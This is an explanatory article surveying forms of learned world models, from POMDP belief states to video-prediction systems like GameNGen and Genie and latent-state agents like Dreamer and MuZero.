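# What form a learned world model could take: video, latent states, symbols and playable worlds

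## What a world model is, and what its form means

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents an environment and predicts how that environment changes, usually in response to an action. A robot can use one to estimate where a box will end up before pushing it, and a game-playing program can use one to estimate where its car will be after a turn of the wheel. World models can be networks that generate video, networks that predict a short list of numbers, ordinary computer programs, or generated 3D scenes. Researchers disagree about which form a world model should take.

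The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine recounts in *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Early AI programs used hand-built models that did not scale beyond toy settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Learned models followed soon after, with Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 combining real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. In the same year, *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to model an environment's dynamics and its future rewards. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*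 (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) already used the term, and improved plans by passing them through a chain of learned models. The current wave of work began with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained agents on raw images from video games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that paper made the approach work at scale on pixels, using new tools for an old idea.

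### The loop of action, state and observation

Most technical definitions of a world model start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of an agent acting in an environment it cannot fully see. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods for POMDPs from operations research into AI.

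In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment is in some state s at any moment. When the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability given by the transition model p(s′|s,a). The agent receives only an observation of the state, o, such as a camera frame or a sensor reading, with a probability given by the observation function p(o|s), and then acts again. A POMDP also has a reward function, which scores how well the agent is doing.

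The state is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what can happen next. "Markov" in the name means that, given s and a, knowing earlier states does not improve the prediction of s′. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct set of these functions. A learned world model has to get them from experience, as in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) and nearly all current work.

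### A room with a key and a door

Suppose an agent is in a room of 5 by 5 squares, with a key on one square and a locked door in one wall. The agent occupies one square and faces one of four directions. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick up the key, or use it to open the door. Its camera shows only what is in front of it.

If the layout never changes, four facts describe the whole situation: the agent's position (25 options), its heading (4), whether it has taken the key (2) and whether the door is open (2). That makes at most 25 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. The real number is smaller, since the door cannot be open while the key is still on the floor. Identifying one of 400 states takes under 9 bits.

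One 64 by 64 colour frame from the camera is 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, or more than 98,000 bits at the usual 8 bits each. Yet the frame gives the agent less information about the state than the 9 bits that identify it. Under steady lighting, 400 states can produce at most 400 different frames, and in practice they produce fewer because many states look alike.

Suppose the agent opens the door and then turns away. The frame shows bare wall, as it would if the door were still locked. When the agent turns back, the view will depend on what it did earlier, which the current frame doesn't show. A single observation is therefore usually not enough to predict from.

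The problem also arises outside toy rooms. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that, if it acts on its latest observation alone, does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Motion causes a similar difficulty. cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov* describes a task from Schmidhuber's 1990 work in which a controller balances a pole on a cart. The controller receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but not how fast either is changing, so it has to infer both speeds from successive readings.

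Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing experiment gives some idea of how much an agent loses by acting on the current frame alone. Their agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into 32 numbers. A recurrent memory network predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its own memory. A controller with only 867 parameters steers, accelerates and brakes. They trained the vision and memory networks on 10,000 runs of random driving. When the controller received only the compressed current frame, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored an average of 632 over 100 trials. When the controller also received the memory network's internal state, the average rose to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the task.

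Part of that gap came from the frame-only controller's lack of capacity rather than its lack of memory, since a version with one extra layer reached 788. The memory network's internal numbers serve as both a record of the past and a forecast, and the experiment does not separate the two.

### Belief states and rollouts

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep track of which states are possible and how likely each one is. That probability distribution, given all observations and actions so far, is the belief state b. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

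b′(s′) ∝ p(o|s′) × Σₛ p(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum on the right applies the transition model to the old belief to give a prediction. Multiplying by p(o|s′) corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states that are more likely to have produced the observation. The result then needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four squares in a row. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, while a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. An agent that could equally well be on any of the plain squares starts with the belief (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east and does not see the goal. Prediction alone would put a third of the probability on the goal square, but the observation rules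 that square out, and rescaling the rest gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent can now be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although neither observation by itself distinguishes between the plain squares.

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. The belief state can be large. In the key-and-door room it contains up to 400 probabilities, although any one state fits in 9 bits.

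The summary can take forms other than a list of probabilities. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a sufficient information state as any running summary that gives the same distribution over the current state as the complete history does. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds explicit belief tracking to language models, notes that finding the best behaviour from belief states is PSPACE-hard (in effect intractable for large problems) over a fixed number of steps, and undecidable over an unlimited number. Practical systems therefore approximate the belief state. Ha and Schmidhuber use the recurrent network's memory, while *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) uses plain text consisting of the task description and as much recent history as fits in a language model's input.

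A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each predicted state is an input to the next prediction. The model predicts s′ from s and a, then predicts the following state from s′ and another action, and so on. In the room, an agent could roll out "turn left, step, step, pick up" and check whether the model predicts that it will end up holding the key. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) express the purpose in terms of expected return. The agent adds up the rewards that the model predicts along the rollout, counting later ones slightly less, and chooses behaviour that makes the total large.

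Ha and Schmidhuber went further and trained a controller entirely inside rollouts. Its task, taken from the shooting game Doom, was to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. When they moved the controller to the real game, it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 required to solve the task.

That result depended on a setting for how much randomness the model adds to its predictions. At a low setting, the simulated monsters stopped shooting, and the controller survived 2,086 steps inside the model, close to the maximum of 2,100. In the real game it survived 193 steps, no better than random play at 210. At a higher setting, it survived 918 steps inside the model and 1,092 in the game. A high score inside the model is therefore poor evidence that the model is accurate, since the controller may have learned to exploit the model's errors.

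### Three questions about form

People who argue about the form of a world model may mean what information it keeps, how it encodes that information, or what it outputs. Much of their disagreement comes from confusing these three questions.

Definitions of state differ on how much it should include. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) describes state as complete, with every object, position, velocity and property in it. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, a tutorial for robotics, include only what is relevant to the task. In the key-and-door room, a model has to keep track of a scuff mark on the wall if it must predict the next frame exactly, but not if it only has to get the agent through the door. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model did not even keep the right number of monsters, yet the controller still worked.

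Encoding is how a model represents the facts it retains. Zhang and colleagues list several options for the state: a vector of learned numbers, a set of tracked points, true-or-false statements about objects, or physical quantities such as position, velocity, mass and friction. Two models could encode the same information in different ways.

Recent papers define a world model's output in different ways. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), a world model estimates the next observation from past observations and actions. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) starts from equations for a transition model, an observation model and a reward model, but argues that many tasks fit these equations without serving the purpose of a world model.

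You can't tell much about the other two answers from the output. Ha and Schmidhuber's model works on vectors of 32 or 64 numbers, but a decoder can turn each vector back into a picture, so the model can also produce something like video. Zidan and colleagues treat that decoder as optional. Without it, the model makes the same predictions, but nobody can watch them.

World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, proposed in June 2026 to sort world models by output into renderers, simulators and planners. A renderer outputs observations, as pixels for people to look at. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that a person or program can compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions. Google's Genie 3, which generates interactive video, counts as a renderer. World Labs presents its own product Marble, which generates explorable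 3D environments, as a first move into simulators, which it considers the most consequential category. The company has a commercial interest in that ranking, but the three categories are useful whether or not one accepts it.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that the split maps neatly onto the POMDP. The simulator corresponds to the transition model and the renderer to the observation function, while the planner compares the futures they predict and picks an action. So one person can use "world model" to mean a source of images, another a source of states and a third a source of actions. They may also disagree about whether all three qualify. Zhang and colleagues hold that a world model is not by itself a policy (a rule for choosing actions). On their definition, a planner can use a world model but doesn't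 have to.

The Shanghai team's main objection is that the scheme classifies a representation's outputs without describing the representation, since one internal model could in principle produce pixels, states and actions on request. This seems right, and it is why the team adds a second axis for how a system represents the world. That axis groups together Dreamer and JEPA, two families of models that predict a compressed state, although people use them differently. The team also cautions that Marble's collision meshes are input for a physics engine, not a learned model of how things move, so a system can output a state and still rely on other software to predict what happens next.

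### Separate and implicit models

The discussion so far has assumed that the world model is a separate, identifiable part of the agent. In Ha and Schmidhuber's agent for the racing task, the vision and memory networks form the world model and have about 4.8 million parameters, while the controller has 867. Only the controller has access to the reward, so one could keep the world model and train a new controller for a different goal. An agent with a separate world model does not necessarily plan with it. The racing controller uses the memory network's current state but never simulates future steps.

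Many systems have no separate world model. Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy directly on reward, and what the policy learns about its environment is spread through its parameters. Such a policy might reliably fetch the key and open the door, but it can't be used to predict what would have happened if it had turned left instead. Zidan and colleagues see a continuum between model-free and model-based learning, since many strong agents combine the two. Zhang and colleagues describe world action models, robot policies that tie the choice of action to a prediction of future observations but need not contain a separate world model when they run.

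The question is sharpest for large language models, because they are trained only to predict the next piece of text. According to Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah think that something like Craik's small-scale model must exist inside them. Quanta itself concludes that language models appear to learn "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that don't form a coherent whole. Researchers can test a separate world model by comparing its predictions with what happens, but with an implicit one they first have to establish that it exists.

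### Five views

Current opinion about the form a world model will or should take falls into five broad views.

- Video-like models predict future observations, normally camera frames, and can learn from the huge supply of recorded video.
- Latent-state models compress observations into a learned vector and predict the next vector, so they can drop visual detail that does not help.
- Symbolic models describe the environment as named objects, properties and relations, with explicit rules for how these change, often in the form of a program.
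- On the game-like view, the model should be a playable environment with persistent state, rules, a set of actions and a renderer.
- Some researchers would choose no form in advance, and expect a network that trains on another task, such as predicting text, to develop whatever internal structure that task rewards.

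## Video-like models that predict what a camera would see

A video-like world model learns by predicting the next camera frame from earlier frames and actions. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads the Genie models at Google DeepMind, argues that predicting what follows each of an agent's actions gives a network a representation of the world, much as predicting the next word gives it a representation of language.

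### From a key press to a frame

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, describe one such system in enough detail to follow a single frame from start to finish. Their model, GameNGen, simulates Doom. An ordinary game engine repeats two operations many times a second: it updates the game's state in response to the player's input, then renders that state as pixels. GameNGen does both jobs with a neural network that has no access to the game's memory. It learns the distribution

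q(oₙ | o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, a₁, …, aₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next frame oₙ, given the earlier frames and all actions so far. In practice the network receives only the last 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of play. It produces a frame as follows.

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and can restore them, turns each 8 by 8 patch of pixels into four numbers. A frame of 320 by 256 pixels shrinks from 245,760 numbers to 5,120.
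2. The player presses a key. The model looks up a learned vector for that key and adds it to the list of recent actions.
3. The generating network starts from 5,120 random numbers and removes noise from them in four passes, using the past frames and actions as a guide.
4. A decoder turns the result into a picture for the player.
5. The compressed frame joins the stored history, the oldest one drops out, and the cycle starts again.

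Each pass takes 10 milliseconds, and so does decoding. Four passes plus decoding therefore take 50 milliseconds per frame, or 20 frames per second, on one of Google's AI chips.

The noise removal in step 3 is called diffusion. In training, the researchers take the compressed version x₀ of a real next frame and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here t is the noise level, not time in the game. The frame is almost clean when ᾱₜ is close to 1 and almost pure noise when ᾱₜ is close to 0. The network receives xₜ, the noise level, the past frames and the past actions, and learns to predict v = √ᾱₜ ε − √(1 − ᾱₜ) x₀. The clean frame can then be computed from xₜ and v as x₀ = √ᾱₜ xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) v.

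Other models predict tokens, much as a language model does. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) replaces each small patch of video with one of 1,024 codes. Its network fills in the codes for the next frame over 25 passes, and a decoder converts them to pixels.

In both designs most of the computation happens in a compressed space. GameNGen bases its predictions on compressed frames and never feeds its own pixels back in, so when Valevski and colleagues retrained its decoder to sharpen small details, such as the status bar at the bottom of the screen, later predictions were unaffected. "Video-like" therefore refers to what these models learn to predict rather than to how they represent it internally. DIAMOND, a model from *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), is an exception because it turns random noise directly into the next frame, as Zidan and colleagues explain.

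During training, GameNGen's history consists of real frames, but during play it consists of the model's own slightly faulty predictions, so errors accumulate. In an early version, the picture degraded badly within 20 to 30 steps even when the player stood still. Valevski and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past frames in training and telling the network how much they had added, which taught it to correct flaws in its history instead of copying them.

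The researchers then showed ten people short clips of the simulation next to clips of the real game. The raters picked out the real game 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% of the time with 3.2-second clips. For three-second clips that followed 5 to 10 minutes of play, they did no better than chance. The researchers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell the two apart within a few seconds.

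This is good evidence that the frames look right, but weaker evidence that the model tracks the game. Given the same key presses, the simulation and the real game often diverged after a few steps, mainly because small differences in movement speed added up. A rater watching three seconds of video could not notice this divergence.

### The key-and-door room as video

In the room with the key and the locked door, a model like GameNGen would hold recent frames. With the same compression, each 64 by 64 frame becomes 256 numbers, so 64 frames become 16,384. None of those numbers stands for "the agent has the key" or "the door is open". If the agent turns left, the model predicts how the walls will slide across the view, including any scuff marks on them. If the agent uses the key while facing the door, the model predicts a picture of the door opening.

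There is a theoretical reason to think that this could be enough. The correct distribution over the next frame depends on the past only through the belief state b:

p(o′ | history, a) = Σₛ′ p(o′|s′) Σₛ p(s′|s,a) b(s)

A model that correctly predicted future frames for every sequence of actions would have to extract from the frames it had seen everything about the state that could affect the view. It would need to distinguish an open door from a locked one even while the camera faced the opposite wall, because the agent might turn round. It would not have to store this information in a form that people could read.

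Real models fall short of this ideal, most obviously because their history is finite. Suppose the agent opens the door, turns away and waits four seconds. At 20 frames per second, every frame that showed the open door has left GameNGen's window, and the remaining frames are consistent with the door being open or closed. When the agent turns back, the model can only generate a door that looks plausible. But Valevski and colleagues found that much of Doom's state lasts far longer than the window. This is probably partly because Doom displays health and ammunition on screen, so each frame carries those facts to the next, whereas nothing on screen shows the state of a door behind the player.

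### From single games to worlds on request

GameNGen reproduces one existing game. DIAMOND, released a few months earlier, also learned a separate model for each game, but its purpose was to train agents inside those models. On Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only a small amount of real play, those agents reached a mean score of 1.46, where 1 is human level. *Diffusion for World Modeling* reports this as the best result up to 2024 for agents trained entirely inside a world model. The same method, applied to recordings of the shooting game Counter-Strike, produced a version people could play.

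The Genie models were meant from the start to generate worlds that nobody had built. The first Genie, from February 2024, had about 11 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games. A user could give it a photograph or a child's sketch and then move a character around in the resulting scene, which ran at about one frame per second.

In December 2024, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to three-dimensional scenes controlled by keyboard and mouse. It follows the same cycle as GameNGen, with a large transformer predicting each compressed frame by diffusion. The full model was too slow to play live, and the faster version looked worse. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reported real-time play at 24 frames per second and 720p, with worlds that stay largely consistent for a few minutes. Users could also type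 in events, such as a change of weather. Parker-Holder and Fruchter stress that Genie 3 builds no explicit 3D model of the scene. Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to selected testers on 27 October 2026. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access from 18 November. Genie 4 adds sound and speech, and lets users change the scene in words while it runs. The company discloses much less about how it works than it did for Genie 2. The product page, *Genie 4*, does not specify whether the model uses diffusion or token prediction, how many parameters it has or what data it was trained on.

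The page gives two roles to Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Gemini Omni keeps the simulation close to how real things look and behave, while other Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep events coherent. The Indian Express compares the second role to a film director's, with Gemini planning the steps and checking the frames while Genie produces the pictures. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) identifies the model in this role as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which monitors the scene, checks whether each step of a task has succeeded and changes the plan if the user intervenes. In a robotics experiment, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote a detailed plan and passed each step to Genie 4 as a text caption while the simulation ran. According to Mynavi News, the simulated robot played checkers.

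We cannot tell from these accounts how much of Genie 4's coherence comes from predicting video and how much from Gemini's supervision. So a Genie 4 scene in which events follow a sensible order is weaker evidence for video prediction alone than a similar scene from Genie 3 would be. Google DeepMind seems comfortable with the mixture. The Indian Express quotes it as describing "hybrid world models" as a promising path. These would combine code and language models with pixel-level simulation.

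*Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), from Runway, a company that sells video-generation tools, describes a diffusion model that generates 720p video and sound at 24 frames per second. Runway first trained a model that produces a whole clip at once, in which earlier frames can depend on later ones, and then converted it into one that only works forwards. At each step the network receives a fixed description of the world with its first frame, the current camera movement and text actions, and the most recent frames. Older frames drop out, but the description and the first frame stay. An action can be any phrase, such as "the character throws a ball", and a player can bind it to a key. The previous generation, described in *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), took camera positions, robot commands and audio as actions.

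### The case for predicting video

Supporters first point to the amount of data available. Bruce and colleagues collected more than 200,000 hours of public gaming video and filtered it down to 30,000. They trained prediction networks ranging from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and each larger network ended with a lower training loss. This gives reason to expect further gains from scale, at least in predicting frames, though the gains may not extend to [physical rules](#).

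Video models also don't require anyone to decide in advance what the world contains. In *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, Hawke (2026) argues for learning "end to end", in which one network learns structure, dynamics and behaviour together from data. Hawke works at Odyssey, which sells access to interactive video models. He thinks that explicit 3D representations hinder this kind of training and that language is too coarse. He writes that a language model might be able to reason about how a fluid moves but could not reproduce vortex shedding, the pattern of swirls that forms behind an obstacle in a current.

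Hawke offers no experiment comparing the approaches, and his argument does not favor video specifically. He counts JEPA, the computer scientist Yann LeCun's proposal, as a version of the same idea, although a JEPA model never has to produce a picture. End-to-end learning is a reason to avoid hand-written objects and rules, but choosing video over a learned vector requires further argument.

That further argument is usually that heavy compression may discard small details that matter, such as a distant enemy a few pixels wide. *Diffusion for World Modeling* makes this case against compact discrete codes and credits part of DIAMOND's Atari score to better visual detail. But most video-like models compress too. GameNGen's original autoencoder garbled the status bar. Bruce and colleagues found that Genie responded less reliably to its controls when the part that infers actions worked from compressed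 tokens instead of raw pixels, and they suspect that the tokens had lost some information about movement. Video-like models discard less than their rivals, but what they discard depends on its effect on the picture rather than its importance to an agent.

The most ambitious argument is about computation. In *World Models: Computing the Uncomputable* (March 2026), Pim De Witte, whose company General Intuition trains models on gaming clips, and the writer Packy McCormick ask the reader to imagine writing code for a Manchester United match. One fan brings a home-made flag, and part of the stadium starts a song about it. Some people jump with their children while an old couple sits still. A programmer would have to anticipate all of this. A conventional engine would then have to compute every fan, and possibly every interaction between fans, so its work grows with the number of fans N or with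 N². For 70,000 fans there are about 2.4 billion pairs. A trained network produces the whole scene in a forward pass, one run through its layers, which takes the same amount of computation however many people are in the scene.

The point about writing the code is persuasive. Nobody will write a rule for the home-made flag, but a network trained on enough football video might produce something like it unprompted.

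GameNGen takes 50 milliseconds to generate a frame, whether it shows an empty corridor or a room full of monsters. But a fixed amount of computation per frame also means less for each person as a crowd grows. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, or about 13 for each person in a crowd of 70,000. The network can draw a convincing crowd without representing what each person is doing, which would be fine for a game but not for predicting how a panic would spread from one exit. A conventional engine could also do much less computation if it only had to make the crowd look right. And the computation per frame can still grow over time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 has to take account of a history that gets longer with every frame. Runway avoids that by dropping old frames.

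Runway's network learns without named objects, but its users find them useful for steering it. The system's world description lists the subjects in the scene, their attributes and "laws" such as gravity. Runway says that getting full use out of text control may require separate software that tracks the state of the world and writes new actions as it changes.

### Video without action labels

All of these models need actions as well as frames, but ordinary video doesn't record actions. A clip of someone opening a door doesn't include the commands that moved their arm, and a recording of a game seldom shows which buttons the player pressed. Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that action labels are rare in internet video and expensive to add. De Witte and McCormick use actions to distinguish a video model, which estimates P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ), from a world model, which estimates P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). A model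 without actions can learn that doors often open when people walk up to them, but not what an agent must do to open one.

Genie infers the actions. During training, an encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, but can pass on only one of eight codes, or three bits. A decoder then has to reconstruct the next frame from the past frames and that code. Three bits are too few to copy the next frame, so the encoder does best by sending whatever the past doesn't already determine, such as whether the character jumped or kept running. The codes come to stand for kinds of change, and the network that predicts the next frame learns to use them as actions. After training, Bruce and colleagues discard the encoder and decoder and keep the eight codes. The player chooses a code at each step and learns what it does by trying it.

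*VideoWorld* (2025) describes an earlier method, LAPO, which also pairs a network that infers actions with one that predicts their results. A later method it describes, LAPA, uses such codes to train robot policies before they are given labelled data. *VideoWorld* extends the codes to cover several future steps at once.

Bruce and colleagues have some good evidence that the codes behave like actions. Each code kept its meaning across different starting images. In a model trained on robot videos without the action records, separate codes moved the arm down, up and left. They also tested the codes on CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen. The encoder labelled videos of expert play with codes, and a policy learned to predict those codes. They then used a small set of examples with real button presses to translate the codes into buttons. With as few as 200 such examples,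 the policy solved as many levels as one trained entirely on the expert's real actions.

So latent actions greatly reduce the need for labels, at least in CoinRun. CoinRun is a favourable setting because it belongs to the same genre as Genie's training videos, and because most of the change between frames in a platform game comes from the character the player controls. In a street scene, a passing bus may change more pixels than anything the person holding the camera does, and the training objective does not favour encoding the person's actions over the movement of the bus.

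A deeper limitation is that the encoder infers each action from its result. In the key-and-door room, an agent that tries the locked door without the key produces the same frames as an agent that stands still, so the two would get the same code. In the four-square example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an attempted move east goes west one time in ten, and the code for that step would record a move west because that is what the video shows. A model trained on these codes could learn what each movement looks like but not how often an attempted move fails, which a planner needs to know before it acts.

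Recordings made together with the player's inputs avoid both problems, since they include attempts that failed. Valevski and colleagues trained an agent to play Doom and saved its key presses along with the frames, from its first random moves to its most skilled play. General Intuition uses gaming clips that already carry action labels. This works well for games, but such recordings are much less abundant than ordinary video, and a key press is very different from the command that closes a robot's gripper. General Intuition is betting that what a model learns from games will carry over to physical machines. Hawke describes this as a belief, and it seems to be unproven so far.

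Later systems leave the question partly open. Genie 2 responds to a keyboard and mouse, but Parker-Holder and colleagues do not explain how it learned what the keys do. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list a limited range of actions among Genie 3's weaknesses, and note that the agent could not necessarily cause the events a user types in. For example, if a user types "the door opens", the door opens even if the agent has no key.

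## Latent-state models that predict a compressed state

A latent-state model learns from frames and actions, as a video-like model does, but it predicts the next value of a learned vector instead of the next picture. The people who build these models think most of what a camera records doesn't affect what an agent should do next. In the key-and-door room, for example, a frame is much larger than the state. An agent that compared hundreds of plans by predicting pictures would generate thousands of frames and then ignore most of their contents.

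Most video-like models also work on compressed frames, so the line between the two forms isn't sharp. The main difference is that an agent using a latent-state model plans or chooses actions from the latent state itself and doesn't need to turn it into a picture.

The facts the vector keeps depend on the training loss. Researchers have trained latent states to rebuild the current frame, to predict reward, and to predict the latent state of the next frame.

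### Rebuilding the frame: PlaNet and Dreamer

Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced PlaNet in 2018 and the first Dreamer agent in 2019. Both use a recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state into a memory h and a random part z. At each step the model computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)

The first line updates the memory from the previous latent state and action. The second predicts zₜ before the frame arrives, and the third revises that prediction using the frame oₜ. Two more networks then estimate the frame and the reward from hₜ and zₜ.

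The deterministic part, h, carries facts forward reliably, and the random part, z, represents what the past doesn't determine. If the whole state were random, the model would have to resample every fact at every step and could easily lose one, such as "the door is open". If the whole state were deterministic, the model could predict only one future, even when several were possible.

The model learns by minimising a sum over time steps:

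L = Σₜ [ −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ) ]

The first term is large when the model reconstructs the frame badly, and the second when it predicts the reward badly. The third, a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight β, measures how much the distribution over z changes once the frame arrives. Minimising it pushes h towards better forecasts and discourages z from storing details that could not be forecast from h. The distributions before and after the frame arrives correspond to the two steps of the belief-state update.

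PlaNet searched over sequences of actions every time it had to act. Dreamer trains a policy instead, on rollouts that contain no frames. It starts from a latent state taken from real experience. The policy picks an action, f updates h, and the model samples z from the forecast p, because there is no frame for q to use. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each imagined state. After a fixed number of steps (15 in early versions), Dreamer works backwards to compute a target for each one:

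Rₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ ((1 − λ) vₜ + λ Rₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's estimate, and cₜ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much the target relies on imagined rewards instead of the critic. At the last step the target is the critic's estimate, which replaces all the rewards beyond the end of the rollout. The critic learns to predict R, and the policy learns to favour actions that increase it.

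The second version of Dreamer replaced the continuous z with discrete codes. The third, DreamerV3, was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond because they first have to gather materials and make a series of tools. Every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps per second.

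In the same work, the researchers stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state. They found that Dreamer depends mostly on reconstruction, probably because every frame gives the network thousands of numbers to fit, while in a game like Minecraft the reward is zero at nearly every step.

### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, drops the recurrent state-space model used in earlier versions. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters compresses each frame. It learns by restoring frames that are missing a random share of their patches, up to 90%. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters then predicts the next compressed frame from earlier ones and the actions, removing noise in four passes. This is close to GameNGen's design,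 and one could reasonably class Dreamer 4 as a video-like model. Like its predecessors, though, it trains its policy on imagined rollouts. Its memory is limited to a fixed window of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, while the older models' memory had no set limit.

The researchers wanted an agent that could get diamonds without ever practising in the game, because a half-trained robot can't safely practise in the real world. They used 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including every mouse and keyboard action. They first trained the world model on these recordings, then trained a policy to imitate the players and a reward model to recognise completed tasks. Finally, they froze the transformer and improved only the policy and the critic, using rollouts generated by the model. A penalty kept the policy from straying too far from human behaviour. They also hid the current task from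 the part of the network that predicts frames, because the model might otherwise learn to predict success whatever the agent did.

Each agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes. Every episode began in a new random world with an empty inventory, and the agent had only the screen, a mouse and a keyboard. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model, and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, which had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube gameplay with inferred actions, made sticks in 53% of episodes and mostly got no further.

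Seven diamonds in 1,000 hours is a low rate, but no earlier agent had found one after learning only from recordings. Imagined practice made the agent better at each subtask, but it did not learn their order, which came from a fixed series of prompts. It would probably have struggled without the prompts, because Hafner and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.997. At that setting, a reward 1,000 actions away counts for about 5% of its value, and a diamond 24,000 actions away counts for practically nothing.

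Part of the gain came before any imagined practice, when a policy that used the world model's internal features to imitate the players did better than the one built on Gemma 3. Hafner and colleagues take this as a sign that predicting video teaches a network things useful for decisions.

Dreamer 4 also reduces the need for action labels, which are scarce. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only some of those hours. They used two measures of image similarity to compare the predictions with those of a model trained with no actions and one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, Dreamer 4 closed 85% of the gap between those two models on one measure and all of it on the other. With 10 hours, it closed 53% and 75%. In another test, they supplied no actions for two regions of the game that look very different from the main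 one, and the model still closed 76% and 80% of the gap there. These measures compare images, so they don't show whether a planner could rely on the predictions.

### Predicting reward: MuZero and value equivalence

A model that has to rebuild frames will spend effort on anything that fills the screen. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, has no decoder. It consists of three functions:

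- Representation: z⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) turns past observations into a latent state.
- Dynamics: (rᵏ, zᵏ) = g(zᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a latent state and an action, and gives a reward and the next latent state.
- Prediction: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(zᵏ) gives a probability for each possible action and an estimate of future reward.

In MuZero, h is a function, not the memory it denotes in Dreamer. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible action sequences. It uses g to move through the tree, p to decide which branches to explore and v to evaluate the states they lead to.

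In training, MuZero encodes a moment from a past game, then applies g once for each of the next five actions the agent took. The loss compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with how the game turned out, and the predicted action probabilities with the tree search's choices. Because the loss never compares a latent state with a frame or anything else in the environment, the state can leave out any fact that doesn't help with these three predictions. MuZero still matched the earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero's designers had given it the rules.

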